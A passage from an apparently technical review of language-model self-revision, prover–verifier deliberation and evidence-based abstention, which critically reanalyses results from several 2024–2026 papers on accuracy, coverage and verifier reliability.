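Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. Deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the conversation often stopped the repetition without solving the task. For GLM-4 9B on length tasks, this made a new draft 49 percentage points more likely at the next step but raised eventual success by only 5 points, to 8.3%. When Jiang and colleagues extended 144 failed runs to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, while 113 still failed and 19 ran out of room in the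 model's context.

### Repairs that outnumbered the losses

The best case for repeated revision comes from *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026). The method starts with eight separate solutions to a mathematics problem. In each of four rounds, the model rewrites or continues every solution, criticises it, and uses the criticism to correct it. The method then selects the most common final answer, without using an outside verifier.

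The most important comparison is with a plain vote among eight unrevised solutions. Revision raised average accuracy over five sets of problems by between 4 and 12 points for four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The largest gain on any single set was on MATH500 (500 problems), where Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 29.4% to 58.0%. Bilal and colleagues tracked the winning answer after each round and found that it continued to change from wrong to right, and only occasionally from right to wrong.

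The vote helps to keep those losses low. If six of the eight solutions are right and a revision makes one of them wrong, the right answer still wins. Among individual solutions, though, the correction step broke more than it fixed for some models and rounds. In a geometry problem that the paper works through, one solution was right in the second and third rounds and wrong in the fourth, but five of the other seven were right, so the vote still gave the right answer.

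It is less clear that criticism produced the gains. When the corrector saw the solution without a critique, Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6% on MATH500, keeping about nine-tenths of the improvement. The critique contributed more on other sets, including a third of the gain on AMC competition problems, though that set has only 40 questions. The measure of harmful corrections also leaves out the rewrite at the start of each round, so the rewrite may account for much of the improvement. The paper's example of a successful critique doesn't show that criticism helps, because the solution had the right answer, 28°, both before and after the criticism, and the criticism proposed an equation whose solution is −34°.

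The method also uses more computation, with 104 model calls per problem compared with 8 for the plain vote. A fair test would give the vote as much computation. Accuracy from voting tends to level off as votes are added, as Brown and colleagues found with thousands of samples, so more votes alone would probably not have doubled the small model's accuracy. But they might well have matched the 2.6-point gain of the mathematics-trained Qwen model on the same problems.

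The results also don't show that four rounds are better than two. With eight solutions per problem, Ministral 8B scored 45.0% on the AMC problems after two rounds and 42.5% after four, while Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 25.0% to 32.5%. Each problem is worth 2.5 percentage points, so these are differences of one and three problems, too small to mean much.

### Why the experiments disagree

The studies differ in what protects a right answer from another round, and that accounts for much of the disagreement.

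| | Source of feedback | What protects a right answer | Effect of more rounds | Option to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song | Same model in a new session | Not applicable, since nobody revises the text | Many more false alarms, few more errors found | No |
| Samanta and colleagues | The model's own verdict | Approval, and in the final version a return to the first answer | A loss, or a gain with the return | No |
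| Tao and colleagues | None, or one bit from an oracle | Only the oracle, where there is one | Little or nothing after the first revision | On one task, not scored |
| Jiang and colleagues | An exact program | The loop stops at success | Large gains for some models, a plateau for others | No |
| Bilal and colleagues | The model's own critique | A vote among eight solutions | Gains over a plain vote | No |

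Model size and subject can't explain the contrast between Samanta's results and Bilal's, because both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics. The kind of vote may matter more. Samanta and colleagues took nine verdicts on one solution, which barely changed the model's ability to judge it. Bilal and colleagues took a vote among eight solutions, where an isolated mistake has little influence.

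Starting accuracy matters too. The largest improvement came from a model that was initially right less than a third of the time, while most of Tao's models initially answered more than 75% of the mathematics questions correctly. A long calculation also offers more to repair than a short answer, such as a choice among four options or a film rating, which has no intermediate steps to go back to. Samanta and colleagues found that a new attempt was two to four times as likely to succeed if the system had removed the first real error rather than only a later consequence of it.

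### What happens when the right reply is "I don't know"

None of the five experiments counts abstentions. Song measures errors found and false alarms, Jiang and colleagues measure whether a draft meets its requirements, and Samanta's and Bilal's groups measure only accuracy. Tao's questions about the order of events include an instruction to answer "unknown" if the text doesn't determine the answer, but responses are scored only as right or wrong.

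The revision formula also applies to unanswerable questions if a is the correct-abstention rate, k is the share of abstentions kept after another round, and r is the share of unsupported answers that turn into abstentions. These rates can differ from the ones for accuracy. In the MM-AQA runs, extra rounds raised GPT-5's accuracy on answerable questions but lowered its correct abstentions, so measuring accuracy alone would have shown only an improvement.

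Samanta's safeguard would cause problems for the same reason. If the verifier rejects an unsupported answer in every round, the loop runs to its limit and the system restores the first answer. This recovers many right answers that revision had spoiled when every test question has an answer, but on an unanswerable question it gives the user the answer that the verifier kept rejecting.

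## Making the reasoner defend its answer: prover–verifier deliberation

Some pipelines treat a changed answer as a warning, whereas the revision loops described so far count it as progress. These pipelines use the extra rounds to test one answer rather than to produce a better one. They question the reasoner about its answer, release the answer if the reasoner defends it successfully, and abstain if the reasoner abandons it or the verifier still does not accept it.

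### Reviewers and rivals in 2024

Feng and colleagues tried two early designs. In the cooperative one, the judge model mentioned earlier rules on an answer after reading comments from three reviewers, which can be other models or the same model in three specialist roles. When the same model plays all three roles, it first writes a passage of background knowledge from the viewpoint of each field, then reviews the answer using that passage. The judge followed the majority of the comments 84% of the time. The researchers examined ten cases where it sided with the minority, and in eight of them the minority comment contained new information.

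In the competitive design, other models supply three rival answers, each with a passage that supports it. The reasoner answers the question again after reading each passage, and the system abstains if the answer changes in most of these trials.

The experiments used Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 model) on four question sets. One of the two designs had the highest precision in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Feng and colleagues don't publish coverage, but they give precision and the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so it can be derived:

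coverage = (right share − wrong share) / (2 × precision − 1)

The table shows ChatGPT's results on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The last two columns are derived in a similar way. The baseline abstains when the model assigns its answer a probability below a threshold.

| ChatGPT on MMLU | Coverage | Precision | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | 77% | 77.4% | 41% | 16% |
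| Cooperative, same model | 64% | 84.1% | 65% | 24% |
| Cooperative, other models | 65% | 78.0% | 52% | 28% |
| Competitive | 34% | 94.7% | 94% | 54% |

The competitive design was precise largely because it withheld more than half of the right answers. Per 100 questions, it gave 32 right answers and 2 wrong ones, compared with 59 and 17 for the threshold. Its abstentions also separated wrong answers from right ones better, with a d′ of 1.45 compared with 0.77 for the threshold. The cooperative design's results depended more on the model. With Mistral 7B as its own reviewer, precision on MMLU was 57%, the same as with the threshold, but it answered about half as many questions.

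Feng and colleagues also tested questions that a model should always decline, including ambiguous ones and ones about elections held after its training data ended. The competitive design abstained most often on average. But this test has no answerable questions, so it favours designs that abstain too much, and the competitive design withholds 54% of its right answers on ordinary questions.

### Three to five claims and a challenge

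Sedoc and colleagues based their protocol, prover–verifier deliberation, on interactive proofs. In that branch of computer science, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true by answering the verifier's questions. In the protocol, both are language models with no special training, and the reasoner is the prover.

The reasoner chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and writes one sentence on why it is correct, three to five separate claims that support it, and a paragraph of reasoning. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim that looks weakest. After a challenge, the reasoner must defend that claim and may change its answer. The exchange ends when the verifier accepts or rejects the answer. If it has done neither after 12 turns, the answer is automatically rejected. Each model keeps its own conversation history, and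 the verifier sees only what the reasoner submits, not its private reasoning.

The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the reasoner has never changed it. If the reasoner switches from B to C under questioning and the verifier accepts C, the system still withholds the answer, because the switch suggests the reasoner was unsure. The iterative pipeline of Madhusudhan and colleagues would have given the user C.

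One example from the paper is a question about a quick diagnostic kit for a retrovirus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the option of sequencing the virus's cDNA (a DNA copy of its RNA) and building a real-time PCR test. One of its claims was that RNA must be converted to cDNA before sequencing. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected that modern machines can sequence RNA directly. Sonnet conceded this but kept its answer, arguing that cDNA was still the standard validated method, and Haiku accepted the answer. The system therefore counts an answer as unchanged even if the reasoner has revised its argument.

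This protocol is more lenient than one that requires an answer to pass every check, because a challenge does not count as a failed check and a single acceptance ends the exchange. Each challenge may expose a wrong answer, but it also gives the reasoner another chance to persuade the verifier to accept it.

### Results on GPQA Diamond

The main test was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 GPQA questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, one of them correct, and the reasoner must pick one. The test therefore measures how well the system withholds wrong answers, not whether it recognises unanswerable questions. Throughout this section, d′ measures how well the system distinguishes wrong answers from right ones.

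The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published rates. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the reasoner's final answer, which may differ from its first.

| Reasoner and verifier | Coverage | Precision | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 22 of 46 | 24 of 152 | about 3 |
| The same, challenge-first | 65% | 89.9% | 27 of 40 | 42 of 158 | about 6 |
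| Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, one call | 63% | 83.9% | 22 of 42 | 52 of 156 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 42 of 44 | 71 of 154 | about 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 8 of 11 | 78 of 187 | about 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5-pro, up to six attempts | 75% | 97.3% | 10 of 14 | 40 of 184 | about 29 |

The challenge-first prompt tells the verifier to challenge by default and to accept only airtight reasoning. With it, the system released 12 fewer right answers and 11 fewer wrong ones. The prompt raised d′ only slightly, from 0.95 to 1.08, so it mainly made Haiku stricter.

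GPT-5.4 paired with its smaller version had the highest d′, about 1.8. Only two of the 85 answers the pair accepted were wrong, though with so few answers its true precision could be as low as 92%. Its results varied greatly by subject. Sedoc and colleagues point to chemistry, where every accepted answer was right, as evidence that a small verifier can spot a broken step in a derivation without knowing the answer. But the pair accepted only 15 of the 93 chemistry answers, and 42 of the 78 it withheld were right.

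Whether a check is worth having depends on how often the reasoner is wrong. Compared with releasing every final answer, Haiku's standard check withheld 24 right answers and 22 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about 1.1 times as much harm as a right one does good. Gemini 3.1 Pro already got 94% of the questions right, and Flash-Lite withheld 78 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does nearly ten times as much harm as a right one does good. The break-even ratios were far lower on MM-AQA, where almost half of the questions had no right answer to withhold.

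The results for a given pairing may also be less stable than the table suggests. In another set of GPQA runs in the paper's appendix, apparently with the same Sonnet and Haiku models, the standard protocol answered 54.5% of the questions at 93.5% precision. The difference from 77% coverage is too large to be sampling error, and the paper doesn't explain it.

### Which model should do the checking

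In the one-call version, Sonnet writes both sides of the exchange in a single response. It always accepted its own answer until the researchers required at least one challenge. Even then, its d′ was 0.5, about half that of the version with Haiku. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a model struggles to challenge claims it has just generated.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) supports a related explanation with a more controlled test on medical image questions. Six models judged the same pool of wrong answers, drawn from all six. Each judgment was made in a new conversation that didn't identify which model had written the answer. The analysis controlled for how lenient each verifier was overall and how convincing each model's errors were overall. Verifiers were still more likely to accept a wrong answer when it was their own, so hiding the author and starting a new conversation doesn't remove this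 tendency.

This can also happen when the two models are similar but not identical. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired 12 models from four families and found that a verifier accepted more wrong answers the more its own answers resembled the reasoner's. Verifiers from another family helped most, especially for strong reasoning models. The pairings used only the three smallest models in each family, so the size of the effect may differ for frontier models. The finding still matters for MM-AQA, because each of its pipelines used the same model as reasoner and verifier.

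Sedoc's results don't show whether the verifier should come from the same model family as the reasoner. The widest gap in accuracy between accepted answers and the rest, 34.8 points, came from two GPT-5.4 models. The cross-family pair on GPQA, Gemini with GPT-5.5-pro, had a gap of 17.3 points, but Gemini made so few mistakes that a large gap was hardly possible.

The same problem affects their comparison of verifiers. With Flash-Lite, the gap was 6.6 points, and Sedoc and colleagues conclude that Flash-Lite rejected right answers at roughly the same rate as wrong ones. By the counts, it rejected 42% of the right answers and 73% of the wrong ones, although with only 11 wrong answers the difference could be chance. Even if all 11 had been among the 86 answers that Flash-Lite withheld, the gap would have been only 12.8 points.

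Replacing Flash-Lite with GPT-5.5-pro as the verifier raised coverage from 57% to 75% at the same precision. Sedoc and colleagues credit the stronger verifier's persistence, since it averaged 14.3 rounds per question, compared with 1.9 for Flash-Lite. But the GPT-5.5-pro setup also allowed six attempts per question instead of one, and the 14.3 average is possible only if it counts rounds across all attempts. The extra coverage may come from the retries as much as from the verifier.

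A better verifier also helps more on some problems than on others. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as both reasoners and verifiers on mathematics, knowledge and logic questions. Verifiers were more likely to accept right answers on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers had no consistent relation to difficulty. It depended more on which reasoner made the mistake, because stronger reasoners' errors were harder to catch, as Iyengar also found. On problems of medium difficulty, verification improved steadily with the verifier's own skill at solving them. On easy problems, more skill made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only above a certain level.

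### Humanity's Last Exam

Sedoc and colleagues also used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems from many fields. The last two columns are again derived.

| Reasoner and verifier | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy of the rest | Gap in points | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% | −7.1 | 67% | 77% |
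| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% | +4.3 | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% | +27.9 | 61% | 32% |

With Sonnet and Haiku, the answers the system would have reported were less accurate than the ones it withheld. Sedoc and colleagues explain that Haiku was working beyond its competence. They say it challenged answers on topics it half recognised and accepted answers to the hardest questions because it couldn't assess them at all.

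*Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests whether models can find faulty steps in difficult mathematics, describes something similar. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three verifiers it examined closely, marked nearly everything as correct and missed errors in stronger models' work. Haiku, however, withheld more than two-thirds of the answers.

The change from GPQA suggests a different explanation. On GPQA, Haiku withheld 16% of the right answers with the standard prompt and 27% with the challenge-first one, compared with 77% on Humanity's Last Exam. The share of wrong answers withheld changed much less, from 48% or 68% to 67%. Haiku mainly became worse at recognising right answers, which is the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found on hard problems.

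Neither explanation predicts an inversion, since a verifier that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones should accept both equally often. The inversion may be noise. If the run covered 513 questions, as the GPT-5.5 run did, the gap was a little under two standard errors. The way the researchers calculated the gap may also have contributed. If a challenge leads the reasoner to correct its answer, the corrected answer counts among the withheld ones, so useful challenges make the gap smaller. The published tables don't separate corrected answers from rejected ones.

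With the best pairing, acceptance was a real sign that an answer was right, but 41% of accepted answers were still wrong. That pairing changed both the reasoner and the verifier, so its results can't show how much the better verifier contributed on its own. Most fields have too few answers to interpret separately. In engineering, for example, 5 of 16 accepted answers were right, compared with 5 of the other 9, a gap of −24.3 percentage points.

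Sedoc and colleagues conclude that the protocol "knows when it cannot be trusted", because a collapse of the gap reveals, without ground truth, that the verifier is incompetent. But the gap is a difference between two accuracies, and calculating either requires the correct answers. An operator without them can see only measures such as coverage and the number of rounds, and coverage is a poor guide. Opus and Sonnet accepted 67% of their answers on Humanity's Last Exam with 41% precision, while GPT-5.4 and its mini version accepted 43% on GPQA with 98% precision. Using the gap as a warning would require a sample of questions from the same field with known answers. With 100 such questions, half of them accepted, and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the gap would be 10 points.

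### How many challenges a verifier can manage

The idea of a verifier working beyond its competence comes from a theory about people who check a model's claims. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give its fullest version. A reviewer runs a series of checks on one claim, rejects it at the first failure, and accepts it after enough passes. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done properly, c the lowest chance that the reviewer does a check properly, and a the lowest chance that the model responds adequately when the claim is true. If these values are the same in every round, then over n checks

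chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (ac)ⁿ

Both quantities fall as n grows, as they did under the earlier rule, which required one answer to pass every check. The theory's "effective region" is the set of review lengths at which these bounds meet a target for both kinds of error.

In one example, the targets are to accept at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones, with q = 0.2 and a = 1. If c starts at 0.985 and drops slightly each round as the reviewer tires, any number of checks from 2 to 11 meets both targets. If c were 0.85 instead, no number of checks would. A single check could let through 32% of false claims. Two checks would reduce that to just over 10%, but the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims would fall to 72%.

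In the same framework, several small checks can do better than one large one. Suppose someone must verify the product of two matrices, accepting at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of right ones. Multiplying the matrices again is an exact check, but the person is assumed to do it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so they could accept up to 6.2% of wrong products. Five quick randomised tests, each of which misses a wrong product at most half the time, take the same total effort but lower that bound to 3.3% and pass at least 91.1% of right products. This result depends on how tiring each task is assumed to be. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, the single check would also meet both targets.

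These guarantees need a value of q that holds whatever the model outputs. Checking claims at random can provide one. If a timetable must satisfy 20 requirements and breaks at least one, checking one requirement at random finds a violation at least 5% of the time, however persuasive the model's argument is. There is no known minimum rate for a language-model verifier that picks the claim it finds most suspicious. The theory therefore can't certify the results on GPQA, and an "empty effective region" is at most an analogy for what happened to Haiku on the harder questions.

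Zhang and colleagues describe the experimental evidence more cautiously than the earlier paper did. They report that with some pairs of models, an answer the verifier accepted and the reasoner never changed was more likely to be right than the other answers, while with other pairs it was not. They also added two tests in which they instructed the reasoner to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of those defences.

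### Asking eight times instead

Self-consistency needs no verifier, though it is a weak signal on MM-AQA's image questions. In the strictest form of self-consistency, the system reports an answer only if every attempt agrees. On GPQA, Sonnet gave the same answer in all eight attempts on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right.

That beats the challenge-first protocol on both coverage and precision, at eight calls per question instead of about six. It also beats the standard protocol on the answers released, with 130 right and 12 wrong, compared with 128 and 24. The standard protocol is much cheaper, with about three calls, some to the smaller Haiku, but Sedoc's claim that deliberation matches eight samples at a fraction of the cost holds only if one accepts twice as many wrong answers. Some other signals rarely led to abstention. Agreement after a debate among three copies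 of Sonnet covered 95% of the questions at 85.7% precision, and an answer that stayed the same through repeated self-criticism covered 93% at 82.6%.

The case for deliberation is stronger when it is used alongside sampling, because the two methods make different mistakes. The table compares unanimous sampling with the challenge-first protocol on the same questions.

| | Questions | Right by sampling | Right by deliberation |
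|---|---|---|---|
| Both confident | 107 | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Only sampling confident | 35 | 77.1% | 62.9% |
| Only deliberation confident | 22 | 72.7% | 59.1% |
| Neither confident | 34 | 55.9% | 58.8% |

Deliberation withheld 8 of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight samples agreed, but only a quarter of all the unanimous answers. Sampling caught 9 of deliberation's 13 mistakes. Sedoc and colleagues interpret this as a difference between consistency and defensibility. A model can give the same wrong answer eight times without being able to justify it, and it can also argue convincingly for an answer it wouldn't reach again.

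Requiring both signals lowers coverage to 54%. Compared with sampling alone, it removes 8 wrong answers and 27 right ones, so even before counting the extra calls, it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. The researchers didn't test whether using the combination's 14 or so calls for sampling alone would remove the same errors.

The paper also proposes restarting the deliberation until the verifier accepts the reasoner's answer. In the appendix runs, allowing retries raised coverage from 54.5% to 79.8% and lowered precision from 93.5% to 88.6%. The system released a net 50 more answers, of which 39 were right. By contrast, the answers that GPT-5 added with extra rounds on MM-AQA were mostly wrong, though many of those were for questions that had no answer.

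## Checking answers against retrieved documents and scientific evidence

A verifier with a text to consult can check whether the text entails the proposed answer, meaning that anyone who accepts the text must also accept the answer. It can also check whether the evidence is sufficient, meaning that it settles the question regardless of what the reasoner proposed.

*Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) discusses a test question about who owns the rail lines in Victoria, Australia. The passage lists private and public companies that run trains there, but the makers of the test had deleted the statement that the government owns the lines. If a reasoner answers "the operators", the passage doesn't entail that answer, and it doesn't contain enough evidence for any other. If the deleted statement were restored, the same answer would still fail the entailment check, but the evidence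 would be sufficient to answer the question. A verifier therefore needs more than an entailment check to decide whether to ask for a revision, look for more evidence or abstain.

### A verdict built from conditions

The scientific-claims pipeline in *Knowing When Not to Answer: Abstention-Aware Scientific Reasoning* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) relies mainly on entailment. The MM-AQA paper has a similar title but comes from a different group.

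A language model first splits a claim into conditions, usually two to four, that must hold for the claim to be true, and marks about two-thirds of them as critical. A much smaller natural language inference (NLI) model, trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, then compares each condition with every sentence of the evidence. Each condition keeps its highest entailment score and its highest contradiction score, which may come from different sentences. A condition counts as contradicted if its contradiction score passes a threshold, as supported if only its entailment score does, and as missing if neither does.

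Fixed rules turn these findings into a verdict. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the system refutes a claim if the evidence contradicts any critical condition and supports it only if the evidence supports every critical condition. All other claims get "not enough information". On PubMedQA, a collection of questions about medical abstracts, the system answers "no" if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, "yes" if it contradicts none and supports at least one, and "maybe" otherwise.

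After reaching a verdict, the system decides whether to abstain. For each critical condition, it computes the absolute difference between the entailment and contradiction scores. The largest difference is its confidence in the verdict, and it withholds the verdict if this confidence is below a chosen threshold. The system can therefore decline either by returning "not enough information" or by withholding whatever verdict it reached.

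The largest gap between scores may belong to a condition that has little to do with the answer. Suppose the question is whether a drug lowers blood pressure in people with diabetes, and the critical conditions are that the participants had diabetes and that their blood pressure fell. The abstract supports the diabetes condition, with scores of 0.96 and 0.01, but gives no result for blood pressure. Under the PubMedQA rules, the system still answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.95.

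Conflicting evidence can cause a similar error. If one sentence reports that blood pressure fell and another reports that it didn't, both scores for that condition may be about 0.95. Contradiction takes priority, so the verdict is "no", and the gap for blood pressure is close to zero. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that a small gap can mean either conflicting evidence or no evidence, and expect it to lead to caution in both cases. But here the condition about diabetes would again raise the confidence to 0.95. Using the smallest gap instead of the largest would avoid both errors. The paper describes this option but reports no results for it, and no experiment isolates conflicting evidence as MM-AQA does with its contradictory captions.

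### Error rates at reduced coverage

Abdaljalil and colleagues used six models to write the conditions and the same NLI model for every audit. They conclude that abstention matters more than the choice of model and often halves the error rate. The published rates for PubMedQA suggest the opposite, at least for the first answers withheld. The last column of the table is derived from the others.

| PubMedQA | Error, all answered | Error at 90% coverage | Error at 80% coverage | Right answers among the fifth withheld |
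|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 67% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% | 48% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 37% |

The error rate rose for all six models when the system withheld a tenth or a fifth of its answers. On average, 54% of the answers in the withheld fifth were right, versus 44% of all answers, so withholding answers at random would have done better. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests the test had about 200 questions, and most of the differences for individual models are within sampling error. Error may still fall at much lower coverage, as Abdaljalil and colleagues' description of their curves implies.

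The paper also proves that withholding more answers can't raise the error rate if less confident answers are wrong at least as often as more confident ones. The PubMedQA results suggest that the confidence score did not meet this condition.

On SciFact, the error rate fell from about 60% when every claim was answered to about 56% at 90% coverage and 51% at 80%. All six models had accuracies between 39.5% and 40.5%. The ablations show a problem with these figures.

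### What the ablations removed

Abdaljalil and colleagues removed one part of the pipeline at a time, with GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large as the language models.

| PubMedQA | GPT-5.2, accuracy | GPT-5.2, error at 80% coverage | Mistral, accuracy | Mistral, error at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 35.0% | 65.6% | 37.5% | 66.3% |
| No decomposition | 55.0% | 47.2% | 55.0% | 47.2% |
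| No audit | 17.5% | 66.0% | 17.5% | 66.0% |
| No abstention | 34.0% | 71.7% | 39.5% | 66.3% |

Without decomposition, the NLI model checks the whole question as one condition, and accuracy rose by about 20 points. Earlier abstention, to which Abdaljalil and colleagues attribute the lower error, can't explain this rise, because accuracy here counts every question, with none withheld. Decomposition probably lowers accuracy because more conditions give the NLI model more chances to find a false contradiction, and one is enough for a "no". If it wrongly found a contradiction in 20% of conditions, it would wrongly answer "no" to 20% of questions with one critical condition and 49% of those with three. Flan-T5-large, the most accurate model in the full pipeline, fits this explanation, since Abdaljalil and colleagues observe that it wrote fewer speculative conditions.

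Without the audit, the system answers "maybe" to every question and is right 17.5% of the time. Every answer has the same confidence, so no threshold could select 80% of them, and the error rate at 80% coverage should still be 82.5%. The paper reports 66.0%, which is exactly 0.8 times 82.5%, the value on a straight line from zero error at zero coverage to 82.5% at full coverage. The paper's summary score, the area under the curve of error against coverage, seems to include the same line, since it is half of 82.5% in this run. A low area is therefore weak evidence that abstention works.

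Disabling abstention forces the system to answer every question. On PubMedQA, this lowered accuracy by one point for GPT-5.2 and raised it by two for Mistral. The evidence for abstention therefore comes from SciFact, where accuracy was 0% without abstention and about 40% in the full pipeline.

Without the audit, the system replied "not enough information" to every SciFact claim and was 100% accurate. Every scored claim must therefore have had that label, although SciFact also contains supported and refuted claims. The macro-F1 of 0.333, which averages performance over the three labels, is consistent with the other two never occurring. The sample may have been unusual, or the software may have misread the labels. Either way, a system that isn't allowed to reply "not enough information" would score zero. Error fell when the system answered fewer claims, but this proves little because every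 "supported" or "refuted" verdict counted as wrong, so withholding one could only help.

If the labels are correct, SciFact tests the pipeline only on unanswerable questions, and the pipeline did badly, declaring about 60% of the claims supported or refuted when the evidence established neither. The tables don't show that abstention controls error better than decomposition does. Their clearest result is that decomposition made the PubMedQA answers worse.

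### Asking what is missing

A sufficiency check doesn't need a proposed answer. Jain and Garimella ask Llama 3.1 8B five times what information a passage lacks, and a program picks the reply closest in meaning to the others. GPT-4o then looks for the supposedly missing information in the passage. If GPT-4o finds it, the passage counts as sufficient.

The judgment is repeated because it can change from one run to the next. One passage reported that Metallica's earnings in 2004 rose to $43.1 million thanks to a tour, and the question asked how much the band earned from the tour. The model called the passage sufficient in one run and insufficient in another, because the figure might include other income. The test counts the passage as sufficient, though calling it insufficient is arguably more careful.

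The table compares the method with two simpler ones on four of the datasets. In the first simpler method, GPT-4o judges sufficiency directly. In the second, a model either answers the question or replies "unanswerable".

| Accuracy at judging sufficiency | Direct judgment | Answer or decline | Identify, then verify | The same, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue-Full | 59.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | not reported |
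| Reddit | 59.5% | 58.2% | 69.7% | not reported |
| SQuAD v2 | 82.9% | 82.1% | 69.5% | 84.1% |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 69.0% | 57.6% | 90.2% |

The method did best on questions that require linking facts or drawing inferences, such as those in MuSiQue-Full and Reddit. Its default prompt lets GPT-4o accept reasonable inferences, which lowered its performance on SQuAD v2 and FaithEval, where the scoring is more literal. One FaithEval question was what teachers are at high risk for. The test's makers had deleted the sentence about burnout, but the passage still named occupational stress as a hazard, and GPT-4o accepted that as an answer.

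Jain and Garimella adjusted strictness through the prompt. When they told GPT-4o to reject inferences and require explicit matches, accuracy rose by 33 points on FaithEval and 15 on SQuAD v2. Every FaithEval question in this test lacks the necessary evidence, so a system that always answered "insufficient" would score 100%, and the rise there could come entirely from GPT-4o giving that answer more often. SQuAD v2 also contains answerable questions, which makes its rise better evidence of improvement, but the paper doesn't report how many of those GPT-4o rejected under the stricter prompt. It also doesn't report the strict prompt's accuracy on the inferential questions, where requiring explicit wording would probably do the most harm.

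### Searching for the gap

Once a sufficiency check has identified what is missing, the system can search for it. Suppose a question asks where the architect of a certain bridge was born, and the first search finds the architect's name but no birthplace. A second search can use that name, which was not in the question. In the loops described in earlier sections, the reasoner looked again at the same material, so it could not have found the birthplace.

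*Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026) describes a system that gathers evidence over several rounds. A language model splits the question into sub-questions, and a search engine retrieves five Wikipedia passages for each. The model then turns each passage into a short record with a summary, any relevant evidence, a confidence score and a label of supportive, contextual or irrelevant. The system keeps all the records from one round to the next, including the irrelevant ones, so that later searches can avoid directions that produced no useful evidence.

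After each round, the model judges whether the collected evidence is sufficient and, if it is, writes the answer. Otherwise, it lists gaps, conflicts between sources and unproductive directions, and rewrites the query to address them. If the rounds run out, it makes a final assessment. It should abstain if important parts of the question still have no support, the latest searches returned mostly irrelevant material, and successive rounds keep reaching the same dead ends.

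The loop ends early only if the system judges the evidence sufficient. Even when there are signs that further searching is useless, the system abstains only at the last round, so unanswerable questions take the most model calls. If a question splits into two sub-questions and the model uses one call per passage, five rounds take about 65 calls. Each round also gives the model another chance to mistake weak evidence for sufficient evidence. If that happened 5% of the time, independently in each round, the system would answer 23% of unanswerable questions within five rounds.

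Dong and colleagues describe this abstention as the system "knowing what it does not know," but they don't report how often it abstained or whether it was right to. They tested the system on 2,000 questions from each of five collections and compared its answers with reference answers, so an abstention on any of these questions would count as a wrong answer.

On answerable questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article, the system reached 60.8% accuracy with GPT-4.1 mini and up to five rounds. The best of the other methods reached 50.5%, and a single plain search reached 41.9%. Raising the limit to six rounds changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any collection. The paper gives no results for the same system limited to one round, so readers have to infer from its ablations how much the extra searches contribute.

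| Accuracy | ASQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| One plain search | 41.3% | 40.4% |
| Up to five rounds, raw passages instead of records | 35.3% | 56.9% |
| Up to five rounds, irrelevant records discarded | 45.0% | 60.6% |
| Up to five rounds, full system | 49.5% | 65.1% |

With raw passages, the repeated searches raised accuracy by 16 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the model often needs one fact to find the next, but lowered it by 6 points on ASQA, which asks for long answers. More evidence can therefore make answers worse if the model has no organised way to use it. These comparisons aren't perfectly controlled, because the plain search doesn't split the question.

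Dong and colleagues also report that the share of supportive evidence rises with each round and levels off around the fourth or fifth. The same model labels the evidence as supportive, so this share isn't an independent measure of quality. In another test, they mixed in random passages, up to 70% of the search results, and performance dropped only slightly. However, random passages are easy to recognise as irrelevant, so the test provides little evidence about how the system handles sources that contradict each other.

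### Replacing a missing passage

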